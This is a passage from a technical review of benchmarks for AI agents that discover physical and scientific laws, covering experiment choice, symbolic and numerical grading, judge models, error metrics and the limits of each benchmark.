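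The agent's budget is the reference cost multiplied by a random number between 2.5 and 4, so a budget of 243 means the cheapest sufficient set cost between 61 and 97 units. This leaves room for some exploration and a wrong first idea, but it doesn't cover everything. As a final check, the program spends the whole budget and fits the true structure under five new draws of noise. Ji and colleagues accept the world only if all five fits meet the standard.

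This guarantee is limited because every fit in the procedure starts from the true coefficients, which an agent doesn't know. A fit that starts elsewhere can get stuck. Suppose a law contains sin(ωt) and the true ω is 5. If the search starts at ω = 1, small changes in either direction may make the fit worse, so the search can stop there before reaching 5. Ji and colleagues therefore guarantee only that an investigator can solve the world by finding the true structure and starting the fit near the right values.

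They also tested a harder case on 44 of the worlds, fitting the true structure from random starting values to data from randomly chosen experiments. The fit passed on 30 of them. Agents have some advantages over this baseline because they can choose their experiments and suggest starting values to the fitter, for example from an assay.

A second limit is that the acceptance rule tests only the true structure. It shows that data collected within the experiment budget can determine the coefficients once the right form is known, but not that the data rule out other forms. In the example with two masses, experiments with equal masses are enough to measure G, and the true formula then predicts every other experiment correctly, but the equal-mass data can't show that this formula is the true one.

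### Tracing a failure to its cause

An agent that fails may have collected the wrong data or written the wrong program. To find out which, Ji and colleagues fitted the true structure to the data collected in each of the 490 failed investigations in their main study.

In 268 cases (55%), the true structure passed the hidden tests when fitted from random starting values. These agents had enough data to fit a correct program but didn't write one. In another 180 cases (37%), the true structure passed only when the fit started from the true coefficients, so an agent with the right structure might still have failed without a good starting guess. In the remaining 42 (9%), the true structure failed even when the fit started from the true coefficients, so the data were inadequate.

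A second test doesn't need the true program. In worlds that GPT-6 Astra had solved and other agents had failed, Ji and colleagues fitted each agent's program structure to the other's data. GPT-6 Astra's final structure passed in 193 of 210 cases with the failing agent's data, while the failing agent's structure passed in only 11 of 197 cases with GPT-6 Astra's data. The researchers also gave the fitter more computing time, refitting 248 failed programs with four times as many starting points and a longer search from each, but none passed.

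Ji and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the structure, not getting the data. The results support this but probably overstate it. Both tests assume a structure and check whether the data can determine its coefficients. To find the structure, an agent needs data that separate it from rival structures, which can take more than determining coefficients does. An agent with only equal-mass data would count among the 268, even though nothing in its data favours the true law. A more direct test would give a failing agent GPT-6 Astra's data at the start and let it write new programs.

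Another experiment comes closer to this by giving agents information they normally lack. Four agents repeated 18 worlds with every hidden state recorded on an extra channel. They succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, compared with 8 of 72 when the states were hidden, so more than three quarters of the attempts still failed. Getting the number of hidden states right made little difference. Across all nine agents, final programs with the right number succeeded in 8 of 69 cases, and the others in 11 of 93.

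### Do agents choose better than chance?

DiscoverPhysics has a random mode, in which the simulator draws the particles' starting conditions from a uniform grid instead of letting the agent choose them. The agent still sees the trajectories and proposes laws, so a difference in scores between the two modes should reflect its choice of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues compared the modes with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds.

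Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with experiments they chose themselves. Claude Opus 4.7's predictions, explanations and pass rate improved with every increase in the budget. GPT-5.5 started well ahead, but after four rounds only its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's coefficients.

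The open-source models did about equally well in both modes. Wiemann and colleagues take this to mean that these models don't make real use of their experiments. However, the best of them passed only 4.5% of worlds on a single attempt, which left little room for a difference. A model that can't work out the law from good data will score badly however well it chooses its experiments.

Wiemann and colleagues attribute most failures on the harder worlds to too little experimentation, which seems to conflict with the Unsatz result, but the two findings may be compatible. An agent that has never seen a force change over time has no reason to write a law in which it does, even if its data would be enough to fit that law's coefficients. Someone reading the session would call this poor experimentation, while the Unsatz method could classify it as a missing structure. The cause also varies by model.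 In the DiscoverPhysics analysis, GPT-5.5 mostly failed to consider the right kind of law, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures had more varied causes, including problems with experimental design and with checking its own work.

An agent can choose experiments by looking for conditions where rival laws predict different results. With the two mass laws, for example, it would try very unequal masses. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works this way. A small language model proposes many candidate laws, and a larger one selects a main hypothesis and some alternatives. The system then runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most, refits the candidates and repeats. Kabra and colleagues report that their method needs two to five times fewer experiments than the strongest competing methods.

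Other comparisons are less clear. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) tested two disagreement rules against random choice on NewtonBench, the benchmark of altered textbook laws. With GPT-4.1 and a code interpreter, random choice led to the right formula in 11 of 24 runs and each disagreement rule in 10 of 24, but the disagreement rules gave smaller prediction errors. In *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026), random choice was the worst of the rules tested. Its median error in the coefficients was 0.0088, compared with 0.0028 for a disagreement rule and 0.0016 for A-optimal design, a standard statistical method that picks the experiment expected to leave the least total uncertainty in the coefficients.

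Shetty and Braga-Neto supplied the true equation and left only its coefficients to find, whereas Mandve and Fernando's agents had to find the equation as well. In the latter study, even the agents whose experiments were chosen at random first got a set of probes that varied one input at a time, plus an automatic fit to a power law. On noiseless data, that may reveal much of the equation's structure before the selection rule has any effect. So there is good evidence that careful selection of experiments makes coefficients more precise, but weaker evidence that it helps an agent find the equation's form.

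### Experimenting through noise

Noise makes experimental design matter more, because the agent has to decide which measurements to repeat or spread out. Wiemann and colleagues varied the noise in two of their worlds. In one, which has two particles and a force that decays exponentially with distance, explanation scores collapsed once the noise exceeded 20% of the variation in the motion. In the other, called ether, which has 26 particles, Claude Opus 4.7 kept high explanation scores even at 50%. According to its logs, it noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce the effect. But good planning wasn't the only reason for the ether result, because more particles also mean more data in each run.

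Zheng and colleagues found much greater sensitivity to noise in NewtonBench. The smallest noise level they tried, 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy at recovering the formula by 13–15%. Accuracy kept falling at higher levels, but prediction error stayed fairly stable. A small amount of noise can hide the difference between two similar formulas without making either a bad predictor.

### Does a code interpreter help?

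In NewtonBench, a tool for running calculations helped the weaker models find laws but hurt the stronger ones. The table shows how often six of the eleven models found the right formula, averaged over all tasks.

| Model | Without interpreter | With interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-235b | 29.9% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% | 37.6% |
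| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5 | 72.9% | 69.6% |

All five models that scored below 40% without the interpreter improved with it, and all six that scored 40% or more got worse. Some of the declines are small compared with the variation between runs, but those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are not.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that weak models use the interpreter for arithmetic they would otherwise get wrong, while strong models use it to fit formulas and stop looking for a better idea once the fit is decent. GPT-5-mini did use a larger share of its code for fitting than GPT-4.1 did. They also counted phrases such as "what if", which suggest exploration, and words such as "confirm", which suggest refinement. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code even a single time, its share of exploratory phrases dropped sharply. For Qwen-3-235b, which benefited from the tool, the share stayed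 about the same. They stress that this is only a correlation.

In Mandve and Fernando's later experiments, access to an interpreter cut the number of measurements by about half in ordinary agents, which lacked the special selection rules. On medium tasks, GPT-4.1 went from 95 measurements per run to 43 but found more of the laws, 9 of 24 instead of 4, so collecting less data doesn't necessarily hurt. Mandve and Fernando tested only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which Zheng and colleagues had already found to benefit from an interpreter. The evidence that an interpreter hurts strong models therefore still comes from 2025 models.

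### Is a stalled agent short of ideas or of data?

An agent that stops making progress may need a better hypothesis, a better experiment, or a kind of experiment that the benchmark doesn't allow. Shetty and Braga-Neto built a tool to distinguish these cases. It calculates how much each prediction of the agent's current model changes when each coefficient changes slightly. If some combination of changes leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine those coefficients separately.

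One of their examples is a drug that a patient swallows. The concentration in the blood after time t is

y(t) = [F D kₐ / V(kₐ − kₑ)] × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where D is the known dose, F is the fraction that reaches the blood, V is the volume it spreads through, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates of absorption and elimination. F and V appear only as the ratio F/V. If both double, the curve stays the same, so no number of blood samples after an oral dose can separate them. An injection into a vein can, because then the whole dose reaches the blood and F is 1. The tool recommended adding an injection, which is what pharmacologists do.

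The tool gives one of three verdicts. If the data already determine all the coefficients, the agent needs better ideas. If they don't, but another permitted experiment would help, the agent should run that experiment. If no permitted experiment can help, the agent should stop or ask for a different kind of experiment.

Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the tool to 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of differential equations. For 60 of them, one noise-free run was enough in principle to determine every coefficient. A population model with harvesting needed one more run from a different starting point. The last system, an electrical circuit, follows

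dx/dt = (c₀ − x/c₁) / c₂

Doubling c₀ and c₂ while halving c₁ leaves this equation unchanged, so no choice of starting value or measurement time can separate the three constants.

The verdicts are reliable only if the model has the right form. If an agent has the wrong equation, the data may still determine all its coefficients without revealing what is wrong with it. The tool also checks only small changes around one set of values. In the drug example, it therefore misses a second solution, in which swapping kₐ and kₑ and rescaling F gives exactly the same curve.

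There is little evidence so far that the tool improves live agents. In a simulated world with hidden charges, agents with the full system and data from several pairs of bodies found the hidden property in 8 of 8 runs, while agents with data from a single pair found it in 1 of 8. But the first group's prompt mentioned an unobserved property, and the second group's data couldn't reveal it. In a smaller test, a language model was given two experiments, only one of which would help, and chose the right one in 3 of 5 attempts.

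The method has been more useful for checking benchmarks. Shetty and Braga-Neto examined the eleven public DiscoverPhysics worlds and found two in which the rubric rewards a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. To get top marks, an agent has to attribute the force to a "fractional operator" and not to an ordinary power law. In these worlds the two descriptions give exactly the same force,

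F ∝ 1 / r^(3 − 2α)

where α is the order of the operator. With α = 0.5, for example, the force is an ordinary inverse-square law.

Even when a model's predictions in a given world were accurate on average, its explanations often fell short of the pass mark. This happened in all 15 such cases in the two flawed worlds, compared with 5 of 9 in worlds where the experiments could settle every point in the rubric. Low scores can also be the agents' fault. In the dark-matter world, no model's average explanation score exceeded 0.56 out of 1, even though the permitted experiments can settle the rubric's claims.

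The comparison of 15 cases with 9 is weaker than it looks, because one of the two rubrics has another error. It says the force weakens more slowly than ordinary two-dimensional gravity, but ordinary gravity in two dimensions falls as 1/r and the simulated force falls faster, as 1/r². An agent that described the motion correctly would contradict the rubric. The world with this rubric accounts for 11 of the 15 failures. Without it, the comparison is 4 failures in 4 cases against 5 in 9, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18 on the same statistical test). The algebra doesn't depend on these scores, though, and a fair rubric for either world would have to accept both descriptions.

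## When does a submitted formula count as the hidden law?

An evaluator who grades by form compares the submitted formula with the hidden law itself, not just with its predictions. Matching the symbols isn't enough, because the same law can be written in many ways. For example,

sin²(x) and (1 − cos 2x) / 2

look quite different but have the same value at every x. They are symbolically equivalent, which means that algebra can turn either one into the other. An agent that submits the second when the answer key contains the first has found the law.

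The opposite mistake is to accept a wrong formula because its values are close to those of the hidden law. The formulas x/(1 + x) and 1 − e^(−x) both start at 0, rise and level off at 1.

| x | x/(1 + x) | 1 − e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.950 |

At x = 0.1 the two formulas differ by less than 5%, which moderate noise could hide, but they describe different processes. The first is the usual shape for an enzyme reaction that slows as the binding sites fill up, and the second is the shape for a capacitor charging towards a fixed voltage.

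Adjustable coefficients make the problem worse. The formula 2x/(2 + x) belongs to the first family, and at x = 0.1 it is within 0.1% of the exponential curve. But at x = 3 it gives 1.2, while the exponential gives 0.95. An agent that measured only at small values of x could fit its data almost perfectly with the wrong law.

### Why algebra software is not enough

The obvious automatic check is to subtract one formula from the other and simplify the result with algebra software. If the result is zero, the formulas are equivalent. This works for the sine example but is unreliable in general, because the outcome depends on which rewriting rules the software tries and what it assumes about the variables. For example, √(x²) equals x only if x is not negative. A physicist would make this simplification when x is a mass, since a mass can't be negative, but the software needs that assumption as an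 input. The check also misses a match when an agent writes a fitted value such as 0.4999 where the law has ½, because the difference never simplifies to zero.

No checker can be right about every pair of formulas that NewtonBench's operators can express. In 1968, the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every expression in a certain class, whether the expression equals zero everywhere. The class consists of expressions that combine a variable, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. NewtonBench allows enough operators to write all of these (the absolute value of x is √(x²)). The limit also applies when the checker is a language model, since a language model is an algorithm.

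But the theorem rules out only a single method that works for the whole infinite class. It doesn't show that any particular benchmark formula is undecidable, and NewtonBench has just 108 altered laws, all of them short. If two formulas differ, an evaluator can usually show it by substituting numbers, such as x = 3 for the two curves above. Agreement to many decimal places at many random inputs isn't proof that two formulas are equivalent, but for short formulas it is strong evidence. For laws that use only arithmetic and whole-number powers, such as Newton's law of gravitation, an evaluator can always settle the question by putting both formulas over a common denominator and comparing the terms. In practice, unstated assumptions, fitted numbers and messy code cause much more difficulty than Richardson's theorem.

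### NewtonBench's yes-or-no verdict

Zheng and colleagues considered rule-based checks too brittle, so they used an NVIDIA model, Nemotron-ultra-253b, as a judge. The model receives the hidden law and the submitted Python function, reasons through the comparison and outputs yes or no. Symbolic accuracy is the percentage of submissions that get a yes, with no partial credit.

In a test on 120 pairs of equations labeled by people, the judge agreed with the human labels on 118 (98.3%). A much smaller model from the same family agreed on only 83.3%, so the choice of judge matters. With a sample of 120, the judge's true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 94%. The rate also depends on the mix of cases, since a formula that is nothing like the hidden law is easy to reject.

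The judge ignores the values of physical constants, because experiments rarely determine them exactly. The test is therefore whether some choice of constants would make the two formulas equal. One example in the judge's prompt pairs C ln(x²) with G ln(x), which are equal if G = 2C. Agents can miss such equivalences themselves. In a session that Huang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.5 was looking for a law relating a crystal's refractive index n to the wavelength λ. It tried these two formulas as separate candidates:

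n² = A + B / (λ² − C)

n² = A + Bλ² / (λ² − C)

But Bλ²/(λ² − C) equals B + BC/(λ² − C), so the second formula is just the first with different constants.

The rules for exponents are stricter. The judge is instructed that 4.03 does not match 4, and an example in its prompt marks 2.02 as wrong where the exponent should be 2. The designers need a rule like this because many of their alterations change only an exponent. If the judge ignored differences in exponents, Newton's inverse-square law would count as correct in a world where gravity weakens as r^1.5.

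However, the rule's grades don't always reflect how accurately a formula predicts. Suppose the true law is inverse-square and an agent submits r^2.02 in place of r^2, with the right constant. Its predictions are within 5% of the true values over the benchmark's test distances, from 1 to 10, but it fails. An agent with the right exponent and a constant a hundred times too large passes. The rule is also hard to apply to the several laws that have the number e, about 2.718, as an exponent. The prompt gives no tolerance, so the judge has to decide whether 2.72 is close enough.

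Read literally, the rule about constants also merges laws that the designers list as different. Two of their altered versions of radioactive decay are

medium: N = N₀ e^(−λ + √t)

hard: N = N₀ e^(−λ + 3 + √t)

The extra 3 multiplies every value by e³, or about 20. Under the prompt's rules, constants that only scale the output are interchangeable, so an agent could submit the medium law for the hard task and be marked correct even though every prediction is wrong by a factor of about 20.

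### Partial credit in SciLaws-Parallel

A yes-or-no verdict gives the same score to an agent that missed one small term and an agent that found nothing. In SciLaws-Parallel, where each hidden law is a published formula with a structural change, Huang and colleagues instead give partial credit on a five-level scale.

| Structure score | What the submission recovers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant, or the code is invalid |
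| 0.25 | Only the relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The whole hidden structure, with coefficients of consistent sign and scale |

GPT-5.4-mini grades the formulas, and its scores agree with human experts' scores about as well as the experts agree with each other. It accepts algebraic rearrangements of the law and treats exponents as part of the structure. Coefficients normally affect only whether a formula scores 0.75 or 1, unless a wrong sign or order of magnitude changes the mechanism.

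A model can score much higher on the scale than it would on a yes-or-no verdict. GPT-6 had an average structure score of 72.5% but recovered the full law in 42% of the problems. GPT-4o-mini averaged 33.5% and recovered no full laws. A model can also get half marks for submitting the published formula, which some models can recall without any data.

The judge may run small calculations to compare the two formulas, but its instructions forbid it to compute prediction scores and require it to penalize missing terms even when the predictions are close. This is because agents can take up to ten batches of measurements, which in the larger problems total about as many points as the original training set. With that much data, an agent could build a flexible formula that follows the simulator closely without containing the right terms. Huang and colleagues want dense sampling to earn credit only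 if it leads to the right law.

One of their examples concerns carbon dioxide in the atmosphere from 1958 to 2026. The hidden law is a constant plus exponential growth. GPT-5.5 fitted both an exponential and a quadratic curve to its measurements, then submitted the quadratic:

CO₂ = 369.4 + 1.88(t − 2000) + 0.0137(t − 2000)²

The quadratic scored 0.25, although its curve tracks the data. Going back in time from the measured period, the exponential law keeps falling towards its constant, whereas the quadratic reaches a minimum in the early 1930s and then rises again. The agent could not run experiments in those years, so a prediction test limited to the permitted range would have missed this difference.

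Penalizing a missing term is fair only if the agent could have detected it. The screening that Huang and colleagues describe does not check whether the permitted experiments can reveal the added terms through the noise. All fourteen models missed the part added to the Beer–Lambert law, for example, and the score alone can't show whether that problem was hard or impossible.

### Is the right form harder to get than good predictions?

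Kabra and colleagues, who developed the LLM-AutoSciLab agent, measured both on NewtonBench. They call a submission numerically exact if its root mean squared logarithmic error is below 0.01. This error is

√( average of [ln(1 + predicted) − ln(1 + true)]² )

For quantities much larger than 1, the threshold corresponds to a typical error of about 1%.

| Method | Numerically exact | Correct form |
|---|---|---|
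| PySR | 74.5% | 24.1% |
| Bayesian optimization | 68.5% | 24.5% |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 81.5% | 67.6% |

PySR is a symbolic-regression program that evolves formulas to fit data. About three quarters of its formulas predicted almost perfectly, but only about a quarter had the right form. Kabra and colleagues therefore call symbolic accuracy the stricter measure. A formula can approximate a law very closely without being that law. In one example, the hidden law was the sum of a restoring force and a nonlinear damping term. PySR's formula had a low error but included a sine term that is not in the law.

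In most of these results, the symbolic test is stricter than the numerical one. It can also be more lenient, because a formula with the right structure but the wrong constants passes the symbolic test and fails the numerical one. On the hard NewtonBench tasks, GPT-4o-mini with a code tool found the correct form in 2.8% of cases but was numerically exact in none.

A weak numerical test may also explain part of the gap. When a quantity y is much smaller than 1, ln(1 + y) is nearly the same as y, so the threshold allows an absolute error of about 0.01, however small the true value is. NewtonBench's published test ranges for radioactive decay put the starting amount N₀ between 0.0001 and 0.01. One of the easy altered laws is N = N₀ e^(−λ√t), in which N never exceeds N₀. If Kabra and colleagues used the same ranges, a formula that always returned zero would have an error below 0.01 and count as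 exact.

### Different programs that pass the same tests

Results from Unsatz challenge the assumption behind grading by form, that a good answer must look like the hidden law, at least after some algebra. Ji and colleagues scored programs only on their predictions in hidden tests, which included unfamiliar starting conditions, interventions and long runs, and then compared the 230 programs that passed with the true programs.

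| How the passing program compares with the true one | Programs |
|---|---|
| Identical terms | 6 |
| Same links between variables, different terms | 171 |
| Extra or missing links, same number of hidden states | 28 |
| Different number of hidden states | 25 |

The researchers treat two programs as having identical terms if they match, ignoring coefficient values and differences in names. By that standard, 224 of the 230 successful programs have the wrong form.

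One interpretation is that most of these programs are equally good descriptions of the same systems. The count of 224 certainly overstates the disagreement, because the comparison looks at terms and doesn't test for equivalence. It would classify sin²(x) and (1 − cos 2x)/2 as different. Hidden states leave even more freedom. Suppose a population x grows on a hidden resource z that steadily decays:

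dx/dt = xz, dz/dt = −kz

An agent could describe the resource by its logarithm, w = ln z, and write

dx/dt = x e^w, dw/dt = −k

The two programs have different terms but predict exactly the same population. The agent could also leave out the hidden state. The resource at time t is z₀e^(−kt), where z₀ is the starting amount, so dx/dt = z₀x e^(−kt) gives the same predictions. A different number of hidden states therefore doesn't prove a model wrong, as long as no experiment can change the resource separately.

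Of the 230 passing programs, 77% have exactly the true links between variables, compared with 43% of the programs that failed. Programs that capture which variables affect which therefore seem more likely to pass, even if their equations differ from the true ones.

The other interpretation is that the tests are too weak to distinguish the true mechanism from a good approximation. In 105 of the passing programs, the agent left out an exponential, logarithm, sine or hyperbolic tangent that the true program uses, and included no other function that could reproduce it exactly. These programs are therefore good approximations at best, rather than the true law in different notation.

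GPT-6 Astra's solution to the ecology world with two hidden resources shows how a wrong mechanism can pass. In the true system, each population uses up only the resource that feeds the other, but in GPT-6 Astra's program both populations use up both resources. The program still passed, with an error of 0.091, just below the limit of 0.1. The mistake probably had little effect on the error because predictions depend only weakly on which population uses which resource. With the fitted coefficients and both populations at 1, consumption adds only 0.021 to the resources' loss rates, which are otherwise 0.130 and 0.199.

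A stricter threshold would remove some approximations, but most of the programs that passed would still differ in form from the true program. If Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.1 to 0.02, 115 of the 230 programs would still pass. Only six of the original 230 have the same terms as the true program, so at least 109 of the 115 must have different terms. The published counts don't show how many of these are equivalent to the true program and how many are just very close to it.

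Both interpretations are probably right about some of the programs. A term-by-term comparison would reject correct models, especially in worlds with hidden states, but passing the tests doesn't show that an agent has found the mechanism. The evaluator has both programs and can simulate any experiment, so for each passing program it could search for the experiment on which the two predictions differ most. A large difference would reveal a wrong mechanism that the original tests missed. If a thorough search found no difference, the evaluator would have little reason to mark the program wrong for its form.

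## What does accurate prediction of unseen experiments prove?

Instead of comparing formulas, an evaluator can run the submitted program on held-out tests and measure how far its predictions are from the true results. The agent can then write its law in any form, which helps most when a system has hidden variables. Murphy uses this method because models with different hidden variables can make similar predictions about every experiment.

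A wrong law can also predict well. In one of Murphy's simulated enzyme reactions, the true rate depends only on the amount of enzyme and a power of one concentration. The LLM-AutoSciLab agent submitted a formula that also included the temperature, the acidity and three other concentrations. The formula still passed, with an error of 0.018 against a limit of 0.05. Its invented temperature factor, T^0.275, changes by less than 2% between 300 and 320 kelvin, so the tests could hardly detect it. What a good score proves therefore depends on how the evaluator measures error and which experiments the tests include.

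### How benchmarks measure the error

For large quantities, NewtonBench's root mean squared logarithmic error depends on the ratio between the predicted and true values. Suppose the true forces at two points are 100 and 10,000, and a submission predicts 110 and 11,000. The logarithms of the predicted and true values differ by 0.094 at the first point and 0.095 at the second, so both points count about equally. With ordinary squared errors, the second point would count 10,000 times as much as the first. Zheng and colleagues chose the logarithmic version because physical quantities can span many orders of magnitude.

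Without a code interpreter, GPT-5 had an average error of 0.45 on NewtonBench, and GPT-4.1-mini had 4.34. For large quantities, this means GPT-5 was off by a factor of about 1.6 and GPT-4.1-mini by a factor of about 76.

DiscoverPhysics divides the mean squared error by the variance of the test trajectories. Suppose the true positions have a standard deviation of 2, so their variance is 4. A function that is always off by 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 and a normalized error of 0.0625, so it passes because the limit is 0.1. A function that is always off by 0.7 has a normalized error of 0.1225 and fails. A function that always returned the average position would have a normalized error of 1.

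Wiemann and colleagues describe the limit as 10% error, but it applies to a squared quantity, so the typical miss can be as large as √0.1, or about 32%, of the standard deviation.

Unsatz also has a limit of 0.1, but the limit is much stricter. Ji and colleagues take the square root of the mean squared error before dividing by the spread, which they define as the standard deviation plus 5% of the average absolute value. The submission that was off by 0.5 would score about 0.24 and fail.

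SciLaws-Real needs a different kind of measure because its data come from existing research and nobody knows the true law. Huang and colleagues compare each submission with the published formula that does best on the same held-out data. On most error measures, the fit score is

1 − ½ × (submission's error / published formula's error)

with a minimum of 0. If the published formula has an error of 10, a submission that matches it scores 0.5. An error of 8, which is 20% lower, scores 0.6, and an error of 20 or more scores 0.

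Some problems use R² instead, the share of the variation that a formula explains. There the score is

0.5 + ½ × (submission's R² − published R²) / (1 − published R²)

so raising R² from 0.8 to 0.9 earns 0.75. That change halves the squared error, which reduces the root mean squared error by 29%. On a problem graded by root mean squared error, the same improvement would earn only 0.65. An average over all the problems therefore mixes slightly different scales.

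A perfect score of 1 requires error-free predictions, which noisy measurements make impossible. On a problem where the published formula is already close to the noise limit, even the true law might score little more than 0.5. GPT-6 had the highest average fit score, 51.3%, and only one other model, GPT-5.5, averaged above 50%. The best models therefore predict about as well as the best published formulas.

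The choice of held-out data also matters. In one SciLaws-Real problem, agents study how 11 crystals bend light of different wavelengths, and the evaluator tests their formula on three other crystals. For each new crystal, the evaluator fits that crystal's own coefficients to part of its data and measures the error on the rest. The formula's general form therefore has to work for materials the agent never saw, and a detailed description of the original 11 isn't enough to pass.

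### Three groups of tests in Unsatz

Ji and colleagues test programs under conditions far from those in the agent's data. One group of tests starts the system from unusual values or sets an input outside its ordinary range. Another uses interventions, including types and strengths that were unavailable to the agent. The rest run the system for much longer than usual, up to ten times the standard duration.

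In an ecology world, for example, agents can set starting populations of up to 2.5 and watch them for up to 24 time units. The hidden tests include starting populations of up to 7.5 and runs of 80 time units.

The evaluator averages the errors within each of the three groups of tests, and the worst average decides the result. A single average over all the tests could hide a serious failure. A typical world has eight out-of-range tests, six intervention tests and three long runs. A program with an error of 0.02 on each of the first fourteen tests and 0.4 on each long run would have an overall average of 0.087 and pass, despite being useless for long-term prediction. Under the actual rule, it scores 0.4 and fails.

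Ji and colleagues gave PDE-FIND, an older program for finding equations of systems that vary in space, a large set of noise-free data from one world. The equation it found fitted those data well and passed the out-of-range and intervention tests, but failed the long runs with an error of 0.146.

The rule still allows an isolated bad prediction because it averages the errors within each group. For example, seven errors of 0.01 and one of 0.7 average 0.096, which passes.

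### Scoring a random system

Sixteen of the 80 worlds involve randomness, so two runs differ even when the conditions and the law are the same. The evaluator therefore simulates the submitted program and the true one 512 times each and compares the two distributions, because comparing against a single run would penalize a correct program.

The main measure is based on the continuous ranked probability score. If X and X′ are two independent predicted values and Y and Y′ are two independent true values, the excess error is

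average of |X − Y| − ½ × average of |X − X′| − ½ × average of |Y − Y′|

which the evaluator divides by the true standard deviation. Suppose the true system ends at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a program always predicts 0.5. The three averages are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives an excess of 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.5, so the normalized error is 0.5, far above the limit of 0.04. The program gets the average exactly right but fails because it has no randomness. If it also predicted 0 or 1 with equal probability, the excess would be zero.

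In the four worlds based on stochastic differential equations, which combine a steady trend with continuous random disturbances, the program must also predict how often the system crosses a barrier. The squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities must be below 0.03. If the true probability is 50%, a prediction of 60% passes and one of 70% fails.

Of the 30 programs that agents submitted for these worlds, 29 met the barrier requirement but only 14 met the distribution requirement. All 29 were within about six percentage points of the true probability, so the fairly loose barrier limit doesn't explain why so many passed. The barrier tests start near the barrier, which may make crossings easy to predict.

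A program can predict badly even when its structure is good. After 31 experiments, Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, submitted a program with an excess error of 0.023, low enough to count as solving the world. After 13 more experiments, it submitted the same program with newly fitted coefficients. The error rose to 0.071, and this final submission failed.

### A better fit with worse predictions

In an ecology session, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash changed one equation, which improved its training fit but raised the hidden-test error to 126. This result shows why the tests need to go beyond the agent's data.

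In the first program, the equation for the second population, b, included the term −0.054b³. This term is tiny when b is small, but at b = 7.3, where one hidden test starts, it reduces the population at a rate of about 21 per time unit.

The revision removed the cubic term and made the b² term depend on the feed rate u:

(0.189/u − 0.191) b²

The term limits the population when u is above about 0.99, because the bracket is negative, and makes it grow when u is lower, because the bracket is positive. At the lowest feed rate, 0.3, the bracket is 0.441, so runaway growth starts when b exceeds 0.427/0.441, or about 0.97. Doubling b doubles the loss, 0.427b, but quadruples the gain, 0.441b², so no term in the equation can stop the growth once it starts.

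The hidden test that starts with a population of 7.3 uses a somewhat higher feed rate, at which the threshold is 1.8. The population therefore starts at about four times the threshold, and the simulation diverges.

In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submission, the final program predicted worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues examined 48 of these in which the agent had fitted both programs to the same data. In 35 of them, the final program had the lower training error, so an agent that chose by fit alone would have chosen the worse predictor. This seldom changed the verdict, since only 7 of all 720 investigations had an earlier program that solved the world and a final program that did not.

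### Do better-fitting formulas make more scientific sense?

Huang and colleagues also score each SciLaws-Real formula for scientific validity, using a rubric they wrote for each problem from the source papers. A rubric might require that a quantity never be negative, that it rise steadily with one of the inputs, or that the formula include a particular physical effect. The validity score is the proportion of requirements the formula meets, so six out of eight gives 0.75. A formula that hides a lookup table in its code gets zero.

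GPT-5.4-mini is the judge and can run the formula, for example by varying one input while holding the others fixed. Its verdicts matched the majority view of five experts on 92% of 892 individual requirements.

A formula can fit the data without being valid. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula followed the data but failed the validity checks. It contained a resonance peak, a sharp rise around a particular value, that does not exist in reality.

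Huang and colleagues measured how often fit and validity agree by comparing pairs of models on the same problem. A pair counts as an agreement if the formula with the better fit also has the higher validity, and as half an agreement if the validity scores are tied. If fit were unrelated to validity, the expected agreement would be 50%. Agreement was 53.6% across 9,279 pairs, and 66.4% among pairs whose fit scores differed by at least 0.4.

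The first figure probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. It includes pairs with almost identical fit, whose order may be due to noise, and ties pull the result towards 50%. If half the pairs were ties, for example, the better-fitting formula would be the more valid one in 57% of the rest. The second figure is harder to explain this way. A difference of 0.4 is large on a scale where 0.5 means matching the best published formula, yet a third of those comparisons still favour the formula with the worse fit.

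In many cases, models don't have to give up fit to gain validity. In another experiment, GPT-5.4-mini chose one formula from each group of five that it had produced in separate attempts. In 60% of the groups, another formula was at least as good as its choice on both fit and validity, and better on at least one.

Low validity doesn't prove a formula is wrong. The requirements come from the existing literature, so a correct new law could break one of them, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may miss relevant requirements. A formula can also meet the requirements and still be wrong. Since nobody knows the true law in these problems, neither score can show which formula is closest to it.

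SciLaws-Parallel does have known laws, and models with better average fit also tend to recover those laws better. Across the fourteen models, average fit on the real data has a correlation of 0.83 with average structure score in the simulated version. Similarly, in NewtonBench, GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4.1-mini in both prediction and finding the right formula.

The pattern almost disappears across individual problems, where the correlation between fit and structure is only 0.06 for GPT-6. GPT-5.5, for example, beat the published formula for atmospheric carbon dioxide on real data but found only the general trend in the simulated version. It did worse than the published formula for the refraction of light in crystals on real data but recovered the whole hidden law in the simulation.

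The low correlation between the two scores is weaker evidence against prediction tests than it seems. The scores come from different submissions, which the model based on different data, and the simulated laws contain terms that the published formulas lack. How much a submission can improve on the published formula also varies from problem to problem. The correlation could therefore be low even if prediction were a good guide to the truth within each problem.

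### Prediction and explanation in DiscoverPhysics

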